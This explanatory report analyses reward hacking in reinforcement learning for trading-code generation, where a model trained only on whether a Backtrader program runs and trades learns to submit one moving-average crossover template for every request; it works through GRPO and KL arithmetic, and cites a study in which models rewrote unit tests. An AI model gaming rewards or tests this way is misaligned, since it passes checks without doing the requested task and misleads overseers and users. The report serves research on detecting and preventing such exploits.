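# Reward exploitation in trading-code generation when the reward checks only that the program runs and trades

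## The trading-code task, its four checks and the training method

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, happens when a model in training raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. In the trading-code task, a language model receives a plain-English description of a trading strategy and has to write a program that carries it out. An automatic check runs the program on old market prices and gives a reward if the program finishes and makes at least one trade. Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues (2026) reported in *QuantCode-Bench* that a model trained on such a reward tended to submit the same working program over and over, regardless of the description. QuantCode-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of 400 strategy descriptions with a procedure for grading the programs that models write for them.

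### A trading strategy as a program

A trading strategy here is a set of rules for when to buy and sell an asset, and how much. The rules usually use indicators, which are numbers computed from past prices or trading volumes. Entry and exit rules turn the indicators into orders, and the position size is the number of shares or the fraction of capital used in each order.

One short request will serve as the running example:

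> Buy when the 14-day RSI falls below 30; sell when it rises above 70.

The RSI, or relative strength index, is an indicator that J. Welles Wilder published in 1978. It compares the average size of recent price rises with the average size of recent falls and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. In the form that backtrader's *Indicator Reference* gives,

$$\mathrm{RSI} = 100 - \frac{100}{1 + RS}, \qquad RS = \frac{\text{average rise}}{\text{average fall}},$$

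with both averages smoothed over 14 days. If rises and falls balance, RS is 1 and the RSI is 50. It drops below 30 once the average rise is less than three sevenths of the average fall, so the request amounts to buying after a bad stretch and selling after a good one.

Backtrader is an open-source library for the programming language Python, and QuantCode-Bench requires every program to use it. The library works through a price history one bar at a time. A bar covers one period, such as a minute or a day, and records the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the volume traded. The author of a strategy sets up the indicators in one function, `__init__`, and puts the trading rules in another, `next`, which the library calls once for every bar. A program for the running request can be this short:

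```python
class RsiStrategy(bt.Strategy):
    def __init__(self):
        self.rsi = bt.indicators.RSI(self.data.close, period=14)

    def next(self):
        if not self.position and self.rsi[0] < 30:
            self.buy()
        elif self.position and self.rsi[0] > 70:
            self.sell()
```

The index 0 selects the indicator's value at the current bar. The one-line request leaves a few choices to the programmer. It doesn't specify the position size, and neither does the program, so Backtrader trades one share at a time. The request also doesn't specify whether "sell" means closing the position or betting on a fall in price; the program closes the position.

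Running such a program on historical prices is called a backtest. A simulated broker holds imaginary cash, fills the program's orders and tracks the account's value. The backtrader *Quickstart* gives an example using Oracle's share price in 2000. The strategy buys a share after a run of falling closing prices and sells it a few days later. On 5 January the price closed at 24.05 and the program placed its first order. The broker filled it the next morning at the opening price, 23.61, because a program that waits to see a day's closing price cannot trade at that price. By the end of the year the account had grown from 100,000 to 100,018.53, before trading fees.

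The benchmark's requests come mostly from Reddit, the charting site TradingView and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and they vary widely in difficulty. An easy request is for a program that buys a fund tracking the US stock market on the first trading day of each month and sells it on the last, using no indicators. A hard one is for a program that trades Snap shares minute by minute, using four indicators, a profit target of one cent, a loss limit of two cents and an exit after three bars if neither is reached.

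### The four checks

Khoroshilov and colleagues put every program through four checks in a fixed order, and a program succeeds only if it passes all of them.

The first check, compilation, tests whether Python can parse the code. A program for the RSI request would fail this check if it left out the colon after an `if` condition. Current models rarely make compilation errors, which ended only 0.3% of single attempts in the benchmark's tests.

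The program must then complete a backtest without crashing, on price data that spans several assets and bar lengths. For example, `RSI(length=14)` has valid syntax but stops the run with an error, because Backtrader's name for that setting is `period`. The most common crash in the benchmark also comes from misusing Backtrader. Many programs used an indicator, which is a whole series of values, as a true-or-false condition where they needed its current value.

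The next check requires at least one trade. A program that buys when the RSI falls below 3, instead of the requested 30, may run through years of prices without buying. Khoroshilov and colleagues trace most of these failures to entry conditions that are too strict, price histories too short for the indicator, or indicators built wrongly. The result also depends on the data, since a correct RSI program fails this check if the price climbs so steadily that the RSI never falls below 30.

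The last check is a semantic judge, a language model that reads the request and the program and decides whether the one implements the other. It applies three criteria:

- the program uses the indicators in the request, or an equivalent formulation of them;
- it implements the key entry and exit logic and the rest of the strategy's main behaviour;
- it is a relevant implementation of this particular task and not a generic template put in its place.

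A moving-average crossover submitted for an RSI request is the standard example of a program that fails only this check. A simple moving average is the mean of a fixed number of the most recent closing prices, and a crossover strategy typically buys when a short average rises above a longer one. The program compiles, completes the backtest and trades, but it never computes an RSI.

The language model used as the judge has varied. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026), a later benchmark of trading code, reports that the original benchmark's public code uses Claude Sonnet 4 by default. *QuantCode Model* (Chernysh, Ekhtibarov and Zmitrovich, 2026) used GPT-5.4. In both cases, the judge reads the code but does not compare the program's trades with those of a program known to be correct. Khoroshilov and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss subtle mismatches.

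Chernysh and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the benchmark, give the checks a notation that makes the later argument easier to follow. Write $x$ for the request and $y$ for the program. Then

- $B(y) = 1$ if the program completes the backtest, and 0 otherwise;
- $T(y) = 1$ if it produces at least one trade, and 0 otherwise;
- $J(x,y) = 1$ if the judge accepts it as an implementation of the request, and 0 otherwise.

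The success criterion, $S$, requires all three at once. Each of them is either 0 or 1, so $S$ is their product:

$$S(x,y) = B(y)\,T(y)\,J(x,y).$$

If $B$, $T$ or $J$ is 0, $S$ is 0. Compilation has no separate symbol because a program that does not compile cannot complete a backtest. Only $J$ is computed using the request $x$. For the crossover program and the RSI request, $B = 1$, $T = 1$ and $J = 0$, so $S = 0$.

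### Why profit does not count

None of the four checks measures whether the strategy makes money, because the task is to write the program that the user described, and a faithful program for a bad idea loses money. Chernysh and colleagues argue that a criterion based on returns would turn code generation into a search for good strategies and could favour departures from the request. In the running example, if the market rose throughout the test period, a program that bought on the first day and held on could easily earn more than one that waited for the RSI to fall below 30. A reward for profit would then favour the program that ignored the request.

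A trading program can implement its strategy faithfully and still lose money. For MintEval, Wang and colleagues assembled strategies at random from standard building blocks and ran them on two years of Bitcoin prices. The median strategy lost 35.1%, and only 8.9% made money after costs. Most of the loss came from trading costs, since the median loss was only 0.6% with fees and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price actually paid) set to zero. Because the strategies were random, these results are weak evidence about the strategies that real traders ask for. The benchmark grades a model's program by whether it holds the same positions as the reference program, bar by bar, so an exact copy of a losing strategy gets a perfect score, even though it would fail if graded on profit.

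### Reinforcement learning for code

A language model can learn to write trading programs through supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer gives it pairs of requests and correct programs and adjusts it to make those programs more probable. Chernysh and colleagues trained their models this way, after further training on code from trading repositories, so they used $S$ only to grade the finished models, not as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and an automatic procedure scores them, so the trainer does not need to supply correct ones.

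The model being trained is called the policy. For each request $x$, it defines a probability distribution over all the programs $y$ it could write, denoted $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, or weights. Each training step begins with sampling, in which the policy writes several programs for the same request. The programs differ because the policy picks each piece of text partly at random. A reward function then gives each program a number, and an update changes the weights a little so that programs with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less so. The cycle repeats over many requests. The policy can only build on programs it samples, so if it never writes a working RSI program, no reward will make one more likely.

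Code suits this method because a computer can run it. In ordinary programming tasks, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which check that a function returns the right output for a given input. A trading strategy has no single right output, so the checks described in the previous section can replace unit tests.

A widely used version of the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* to train a model on mathematics problems. Khoroshilov and colleagues do not name the algorithm behind their own experiments, so GRPO stands here as a concrete instance of how such training works. Its idea is to grade each answer against the other answers to the same request. For a group of $G$ programs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of program $i$ is

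$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around that mean. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and programs with a negative advantage less probable.

If the model writes five programs for the RSI request, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other four earn 0, the mean reward is 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 for the successful program and 0.04 for each of the others, for a total of 0.8. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.4. The successful program therefore has an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = 2$, and each failed one has $(0 - 0.2)/0.4 = -0.5$. The calculation follows *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which divides the sum of squares by $G$. Dividing by $G - 1$,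 as statisticians often do, would give advantages of about 1.79 and −0.45.

For rewards of 0 and 1 the formula has a simple general form. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds, with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, then

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Training strongly reinforces a success when successes are rare. Once four programs in five succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.5, while the one failure has −2. If all five get the same reward, every advantage is zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), such a group contributes nothing to the update, even if every answer in it is wrong.

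In its standard form, GRPO gives each program one advantage and applies it to every piece of text in the program, so the update doesn't single out the line that made the program succeed. Programs are compared only within their own group, so the update for the RSI request doesn't use what the policy wrote for other requests. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional in the popular training library documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Without that step, the advantages in the example are 0.8 and −0.2, and their signs stay the same.

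Many training runs add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

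which is the average reward minus a charge whose size the coefficient $\beta$ sets. The divergence is the average, over programs that the policy writes, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If the trained policy writes some program 100 times as often as the starting model did, that program's logarithm is about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.04$ the charge comes to 0.18, against a full reward of 1. Shao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04, although they computed the penalty piece by piece along the text and put it in the training loss, so the arithmetic carries over only loosely.

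The textbook's reason for the penalty is that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. Many current runs omit the penalty anyway. Hugging Face sets $\beta$ to zero by default and describes omitting the penalty as common practice, because several studies found that GRPO trains well without it.

### Proxy rewards

The designer of such a training run wants a faithful program for every request. No easily computed automatic score measures exactly that, so the run uses a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the real aim. For trading code, the easiest proxy to compute is the technical reward, $B(y)\,T(y)$, which is 1 if the program compiles, completes the backtest and places a trade. Adding the semantic judge gives the judged reward, $B(y)\,T(y)\,J(x,y)$, which equals $S(x,y)$. The judged reward is still a proxy because $J$ is a language model's verdict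 on the program, which can be wrong.

Reward exploitation here means raising the proxy reward without doing the intended task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts its forms in programming into 54 categories, including rewriting the tests and manipulating time limits. The trading case requires no such tampering. The crossover program runs and trades, so it receives the full technical reward even though the request was for an RSI strategy.

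A faithful attempt, meaning a program written to implement the request, can contain a bug and still earn the same reward. For example, a program that computes the RSI over 41 days because of a mistyped number also gets a 1 if it trades. When a policy exploits the reward, it settles on a working template, which is one program or a set of near-copies that passes the technical checks whatever the request. It then submits this template for the RSI strategy, the monthly calendar strategy and the Snap strategy alike.

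## The original report and what it leaves out

Khoroshilov and colleagues describe the exploit in two sentences near the end of their paper, to support their argument that a benchmark of this kind needs a semantic judge. The model they trained on the technical reward tended to generate "the same working template", a program that traded on the data but had nothing to do with the task. They write that adding the judge to the reward ended this, because training now also rewarded following the request.

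They report nothing else about these experiments. The words "tends to" and the plural "experiments" suggest they saw the template more than once, but they don't give the number of runs or the share of outputs that were copies.

### The missing details

Khoroshilov and colleagues do not name the model they trained, and models differ widely on this task. In the benchmark's single-attempt tests, the share of programs that placed a trade ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-1.7B to 77.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model whose faithful attempts usually fail has more to gain from a template. *Kevin* (2025), on training models to write code for graphics processors, attributes frequent reward hacking in a small model to the fact that when honest attempts fail, the hacked programs are likely to be the only ones that receive any reward.

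The report also leaves out the training algorithm and the KL setting. The starting model presumably did not write the same program for every request, so the exploit may depend on a weak KL penalty or none. Without a reward curve, readers can't tell whether the policy started using the template within a few updates or improved at the real task first and drifted later. In the second case, stopping early would have kept most of the benefit.

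The paper doesn't print the template either, so "the same" could mean identical text or one skeleton with different numbers filled in. A policy that keeps a moving-average skeleton but adjusts the periods to the request has failed less badly than one that ignores the request.

The claim about the fix is harder still to assess. Khoroshilov and colleagues do not say whether the two kinds of run differed only in the reward. The template's disappearance also doesn't show that the model learned to write faithful programs. If the judge rejected almost everything early on, the model would have had little reward to learn from and might have barely changed, neither adopting the template nor improving. The share of programs that the judge accepted before and after training would show whether this happened. The judge's error rate on programs written during training would also help, since the model might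 have moved on to wrong programs that the judge accepts.

The training code might answer several of these questions. In April 2026 the team's GitHub account, LimexAILab, had only one public repository, which was for the benchmark. The team's September paper on specialised trading models reports no reinforcement learning.

The report is still credible because the people who ran the experiments saw the behaviour, and such a reward encourages behaviour of this kind. The report is good evidence that the exploit happened, but very weak evidence of how often or how easily it happens.

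### An illustrative template

The program below is an illustration and does not come from the training runs. It writes out the example that Khoroshilov and colleagues themselves use, the moving-average crossover submitted for an RSI request:

```python
class SmaCross(bt.Strategy):
    def __init__(self):
        fast = bt.indicators.SMA(self.data.close, period=10)
        slow = bt.indicators.SMA(self.data.close, period=30)
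        self.cross = bt.indicators.CrossOver(fast, slow)

    def next(self):
        if not self.position and self.cross[0] > 0:
            self.buy()
        elif self.position and self.cross[0] < 0:
            self.close()
```

`SMA` is the simple moving average. `CrossOver` equals 1 on the bar where the fast average moves above the slow one, −1 on the bar where it moves below, and 0 on all other bars. The program therefore buys on an upward crossing and closes the position on a downward one.

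| Check | The crossover program, given the RSI request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Python can parse the code | Pass |
| Backtest | All the Backtrader calls are valid, so the run finishes | Pass, $B = 1$ |
| Trade | The averages cross upward at least once in the price history | Pass, $T = 1$ |
| Semantic judge | There is no RSI and neither threshold appears | Fail, $J = 0$ |

The public code used to train a language model very probably includes many copies of this crossover template, so a policy would not have to invent it during reinforcement learning. The Backtrader library's introductory example, *Hello Algotrading!*, is a crossover with the same periods of 10 and 30, and the library's PyPI download page, *backtrader*, shows a shorter version. When Chernysh and colleagues collected trading code from GitHub, they filtered out near-identical strategy templates, which they describe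 as common in this field.

Only the trade check depends on the prices. The program needs at least 30 bars to compute the slow average, and then a price rise after a fall. It would fail the check if the price climbed steadily throughout, because the fast average would start above the slow one and never cross it from below. A cruder template that bought on one bar and sold on the next would avoid that risk, and the real template may have worked this way.

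The same program can be submitted for other requests, and it earns a technical reward of 1 each time as long as the averages cross. For the monthly calendar strategy, it ignores the dates and trades on crossings. For the minute-by-minute Snap strategy, it runs unchanged because Backtrader counts periods in bars, so `period=10` means ten minutes. The program does what was asked only when the request is for a crossover of those two averages.

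### Exploitation without tampering

A reviewer who saw this program without the request would find nothing wrong with it, because the code is ordinary, touches nothing outside its own strategy, and passes the technical checks legitimately. The problem is that the reward counts it as an answer to the RSI request.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes two ways of getting undeserved reward. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to unwanted behaviour. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The trading template is reward gaming. A program that tampered would, for example, overwrite the count of trades or edit the price file.

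*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to solve programming problems for a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and a further 3 if it passed every unit test. In one version, the models could also rewrite the tests, and they did. They then tried to solve the problems properly for a while, but this earned them too little, so they went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a different way.

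Trainers can stop that behaviour by removing write access to the tests, as in the experiment's baseline version. That would not stop the trading template, because the policy never uses such access. A monitor that looks for edited test files or suspicious system calls would also miss it. To catch the exploit, someone has to compare the program with the request, or notice that the policy keeps returning the same program for different requests.

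*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a reward as compressing many behaviours into one number, and calls a group of behaviours with the same number an equivalence class. The technical reward creates only two classes, programs that run and trade and programs that don't. A correct RSI program, an RSI program with a mistyped period and the crossover all belong to the first, so the reward doesn't favour any of them over the others. A semantic judge splits that class, but only where it can detect differences between the programs.

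The survey also describes reward hacking as escalating in form, with more capable models manipulating their evaluators and finally the test environment. The trading exploit needs very little of that capability. A policy can learn it just by being rewarded repeatedly for one familiar program, without representing the grader.

### Benchmark scores before any such training

The benchmark's results gave little cause for concern about the technical reward. Across all the models that Khoroshilov and colleagues tested, only 2.7% of single attempts passed the technical checks and were then rejected by the judge. For most models, the share of programs that traded was almost the same as the share that the judge accepted. The table gives selected results in percent. The row for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model before any specialised training, comes from Chernysh and colleagues, and the others come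 from the benchmark's leaderboard. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Completes backtest | Trades | Judge accepts | Rejected, as a share of trading programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 75.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 94.5 | 74.5 | 67.5 | 9.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70.2 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.0 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 2.5 |
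| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 43.1 |

Most failures happen before the judge stage. In an unweighted average across the leaderboard's 17 models, about 31% of programs crash in the backtest and another 18% finish without trading, while only 3% trade and then fail at the judge.

These scores date from April 2026. In September, Chernysh and colleagues still presented the same figures as current for the leading models. Wang and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5 for MintEval in October, but they used their own tasks, so those results don't update this table. The age of the scores matters less here than in a ranking of models, because the argument depends on the difference between two columns.

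The 2.7% figure is reassuring partly because it is a share of all attempts, including the many that crashed or never traded and so would earn no technical reward. A trainer needs to know what share of rewarded programs ignore or distort the request, which the last column approximates. That share is below 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but 43% for Qwen3-1.7B, even before training. This is another reason it would help to know which model Khoroshilov and colleagues trained.

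Even the figures in the last column are probably too low, because they count only programs the judge rejects, and Wang and colleagues found in tests that the judge misses programs that implement the right strategy incorrectly.

The gap can also widen without any training. In the benchmark's second setting, a model gets feedback after a failed attempt and may try up to ten times. With a single attempt, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced programs that traded on 50.0% of tasks and programs that the judge accepted on 48.8%. With repeated attempts, these figures rose to 92.0% and 83.8%, and the gap grew from 1.2 points to 8.2. The model's weights did not change, so it had not learned an exploit. The additional working programs probably came from harder requests, for which it is easier to write a program that trades than one that matches the request.

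### Why a small gap is weak evidence

As far as is known, none of the models in the table had been trained on the technical reward. A general-purpose model asked for an RSI strategy will usually write one, because its earlier training taught it to follow instructions. Among such programs, good ones differ from bad ones mainly in whether the code works, which is what the technical reward measures. Training on the reward changes which programs the model writes, so the agreement may not hold afterward.

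*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, whose behaviour is what the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on behaviour the base policy rarely or never shows.

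The published scores are enough to compute this correlation for trading code, if the judge's verdict stands in for the true reward. Let $t$ be the share of programs that trade and $j$ the share that the judge accepts. Every accepted program also trades, so the two rewards are both 1 with probability $j$, and their covariance is $j - tj = j(1-t)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$r = \frac{j(1-t)}{\sqrt{t(1-t)\,j(1-j)}} = \sqrt{\frac{j\,(1-t)}{t\,(1-j)}}.$$

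The correlation is 0.98 for the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ($t = 0.285$, $j = 0.278$), 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.73 even for Qwen3-1.7B. By this standard, the technical reward looks like an excellent proxy.

Suppose that training turned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a policy that always submits the crossover program, that the program trades on every price history in use, and that one request in a hundred asks for that crossover. The average technical reward would rise from 0.285 to 1, but the share of programs that the judge accepts would fall from the base policy's 27.8% to about 1%, so this would be reward hacking under the definition.

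The correlation of 0.98 between the two rewards does not reveal the exploit because it was measured on programs from the untrained model. Of a thousand attempts, 285 trade and the judge accepts 278 of those, so the rewards disagree on only seven. Even perfect agreement would not rule out the exploit, because a crossover program written for a crossover request earns both rewards, and the exploit is to submit that same program for every other request.

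Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human preferences. In the traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drove roughly as people do, but not once a policy optimised it. None of these settings involves trading code, and a high correlation neither implies nor rules out that a given run will end in exploitation.

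Some kinds of training raise both rates together. Chernysh and colleagues first gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B further training on 5 to 6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code from trading repositories, with no requests attached. They then fine-tuned it on about 800 pairs of a request and a validated program. The middle row of their results is the most informative one here:

| Stage | Completes backtest | Trades | Judge accepts |
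|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0 | 28.5 | 27.8 |
| After training on trading code | 53.8 | 36.8 | 33.0 |
| After fine-tuning on pairs | 83.5 | 60.0 | 58.2 |

After the first stage, the judge rejected about a tenth of the programs that traded, up from 2.5%. The model also no longer gained from feedback. Its success rate was 32.3% on the first attempt and 32.5% after up to ten, whereas the original model had climbed from 22.3% to 47.5%. Chernysh and colleagues therefore suspect that training on raw code had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. The higher rejection rate fits that explanation, but the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B showed no such effect. After the same kind of training, it traded on 47.5% of tasks, and the judge accepted every program that traded.

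Fine-tuning on pairs brought the rejected share back down to 3% and raised success after up to ten attempts to 79.5%. This kind of training sets a different target program for each request, so a model that repeated one template would match almost none of its targets. The result is therefore not evidence of how a model behaves when trained on the technical reward alone, but it does show that the benchmark's standard measurements could have documented the exploit. If a working template took over, the share of programs that trade would rise towards 100% while the share that the judge accepts would fall. Khoroshilov and colleagues published neither figure for their reinforcement-learning runs.

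## Why ignoring the request can maximise the technical reward

Khoroshilov and colleagues published no training curve, but the definition of the technical reward is enough to work out how a model could come to write the same template whatever the request. The explanation has to cover how a program that ignores the request can earn full reward, and why training would come to favour it over faithful attempts, which can also earn full reward.

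### A reward computed without the request

A backtest needs a program and a price history. With the history written as $d$, the technical reward is

$$r(y,d) = B(y,d)\,T(y,d),$$

and the request $x$ does not appear in it. The request may have an indirect effect if the trainer picks prices to suit it, such as one-minute prices for the Snap strategy. Its wording still makes no difference. If two requests come with the same price history, exactly the same programs pass for both.

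Suppose some program $y^*$ runs and trades on every price history in the training set. It earns a reward of 1 for every request, so a policy that always submits $y^*$ has an average reward of 1, the maximum.

Few automatic rewards let a policy score highly while ignoring the request. In training on mathematics problems, the reward depends on the right answer to each problem, so a policy that always answered 42 would almost always fail. The trading reward checks only that the program runs and trades, so programs that pass for one request mostly pass for the others, and a policy can use one program for all of them.

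A programmer who always implemented the request correctly would get almost as much reward as the template. The template would get more only on price histories where it trades and the requested strategy calls for no trades.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this tie in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. When the reward is 0 or 1, every policy that puts all its probability on passing answers reaches the maximum, whether it always gives the same answer or chooses evenly among thousands. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over all such policies. Both papers address tasks in which every passing answer is correct, and the harm they consider is a loss of variety. Under the technical reward, some policies that never do the requested task also reach the maximum.

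### Failed attempts tip the balance

A tie does not explain a drift towards the template. Failures do. Suppose that for a given request the policy submits the template with probability $q$ and otherwise makes a faithful attempt, which passes the technical checks with probability $f$. If the template always passes, the average reward is

$$q + (1-q)f.$$

Its slope in $q$ is $1-f$, so moving probability to the template pays unless faithful attempts always pass.

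For current models $f$ is well below 1, since about half of the single attempts in the benchmark crashed or never traded. Each new request needs its own indicators and thresholds, which give the model new chances to make mistakes that cause these failures. The template always uses the same library calls, which work, and the same trading conditions, which prices often meet.

GRPO turns this difference into updates. Take a group of eight programs for the RSI request, two of which are copies of the crossover template:

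| Programs in the group | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover template | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Faithful attempt that runs and trades | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Faithful attempt that crashes or never trades | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Four of the eight pass, so the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 as well, and each advantage comes to +1 or −1. The templates average +1. The faithful attempts average $(2-4)/6 = -1/3$. (A judge that rejected the two templates would make their advantages negative.)

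The update therefore makes the crossover program more probable as an answer to the RSI request. It also reinforces the two faithful programs that passed and suppresses the four that failed. Each advantage applies to a program's whole text, including the lines that were correct. The line that computes the RSI probably appears in all six faithful attempts, whose advantages sum to −2, so on balance the update discourages that line even though it is correct.

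In a large group, the gap between the average advantage of a template and that of a faithful attempt is

$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = q + (1-q)f.$$

With $q = 1/4$ and $f = 1/3$, as in the example, $p$ is 1/2 and the gap is 4/3.

Sampling can then widen the lead of whichever passing program is already common. Lochab and colleagues show that when two answers earn the same reward under GRPO, the more probable one extends its lead in expectation, because the policy samples it more often and every sample adds to the update. In a small simulation they ran, all the answers started out equally likely, but training still ended on a single correct one, whichever had come up more often by chance. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar result for training with a KL penalty, where correct answers that the starting model favours are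 more likely to gain probability and gain more of it.

This feedback can also work against the template. If the policy starts out writing working RSI programs far more often than crossovers, the feedback favours the RSI programs. A template that the policy hardly ever writes has little chance to spread, because one that comes up once in a thousand answers appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight. The feedback helps the template on requests for which working faithful programs are even rarer than the template.

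### How one habit reaches every request

GRPO compares programs only within a group, so nothing said so far connects the Snap strategy with the RSI strategy. The connection is that one set of weights produces the answers to both. Suppose the policy submitted $y^*$ for request $x$ and the program received advantage $A$. The resulting update changes the log-probability of the same program for another request $x'$ by roughly

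$$\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The product of the two gradients is large and positive when the same changes to the weights would make the program more probable after either request. For a template that is likely, because the policy has to produce the same text line by line and only the request in front of it differs.

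Faithful programs for two different requests have less in common than programs that reuse the template, but they share the class structure, the indexing and the calls that place orders. Because all requests use the same weights, improving at these parts on one request also raises $f$ on every other. The template and this skill therefore spread at the same time, and the outcome depends on which spreads faster. General theory does not settle that. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that every such update tends to concentrate on already common successes, so this tendency cannot by itself explain when training extends what a model can solve and when it only reshuffles existing answers.

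The template may first be reinforced on requests that ask for a moving-average crossover. For those requests the program is a faithful answer, and the policy writes it often and passes the check. The updates make the policy more likely to write the same program for those requests and, through the shared weights, slightly more likely to write it for others.

The claim that one template spreads across requests is the least secure step in the argument. Lochab and colleagues analyse one request at a time, as does Dymetman, and Khoroshilov and colleagues published no measurements that would show a template spreading from one kind of request to another. Without any sharing between requests, the model could still come to favour one program for each request, but there would be less reason to expect the same program every time.

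Once the policy writes templates almost every time, the reward does not lead it back to faithful attempts. When all eight programs in a group pass, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. Now suppose that seven are passing templates and one is a faithful attempt. If the attempt also passes, the policy learns nothing from the success. If it fails, its advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, and each template receives +0.38. The policy can therefore learn from such groups only to make faithful attempts less often.

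### What a KL penalty changes

The argument so far has left out the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting model. With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a known form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

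Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the price history is fixed, so $r$ depends only on the program. The proof is short. For any policy $\pi$, substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ turns the average reward minus the penalty into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

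Dividing the formula for one program by the formula for another removes the constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The probability of a passing program relative to a failing one rises by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 70 billion at the $\beta = 0.04$ used in *DeepSeekMath*. Two passing programs have equal rewards, so their relative probability stays the same as in the starting model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress that this holds for any $\beta$.

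Suppose the starting model answers the RSI request with a crossover 1% of the time, a working RSI program 28% of the time, and a failing program the remaining 71%. At the optimum, the crossover's probability rises to 1/29, or 3.4%, that of working RSI programs rises to 96.6%, and failing programs almost disappear. A training run that reached this optimum would produce a model that reliably writes working RSI programs, so optimality alone does not imply collapse onto one template.

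GRPO's optimum differs somewhat from this one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO multiplies a program's starting probability by a factor that grows with its expected advantage, instead of by the exponential factor. Two programs with the same reward have the same expected advantage, though, so the ratio between their probabilities still doesn't change. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that repeated GRPO training with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to a success rate above the starting model's. Under the technical reward, success means passing the check, so this guarantee applies whether the policy passes with a template or with faithful programs.

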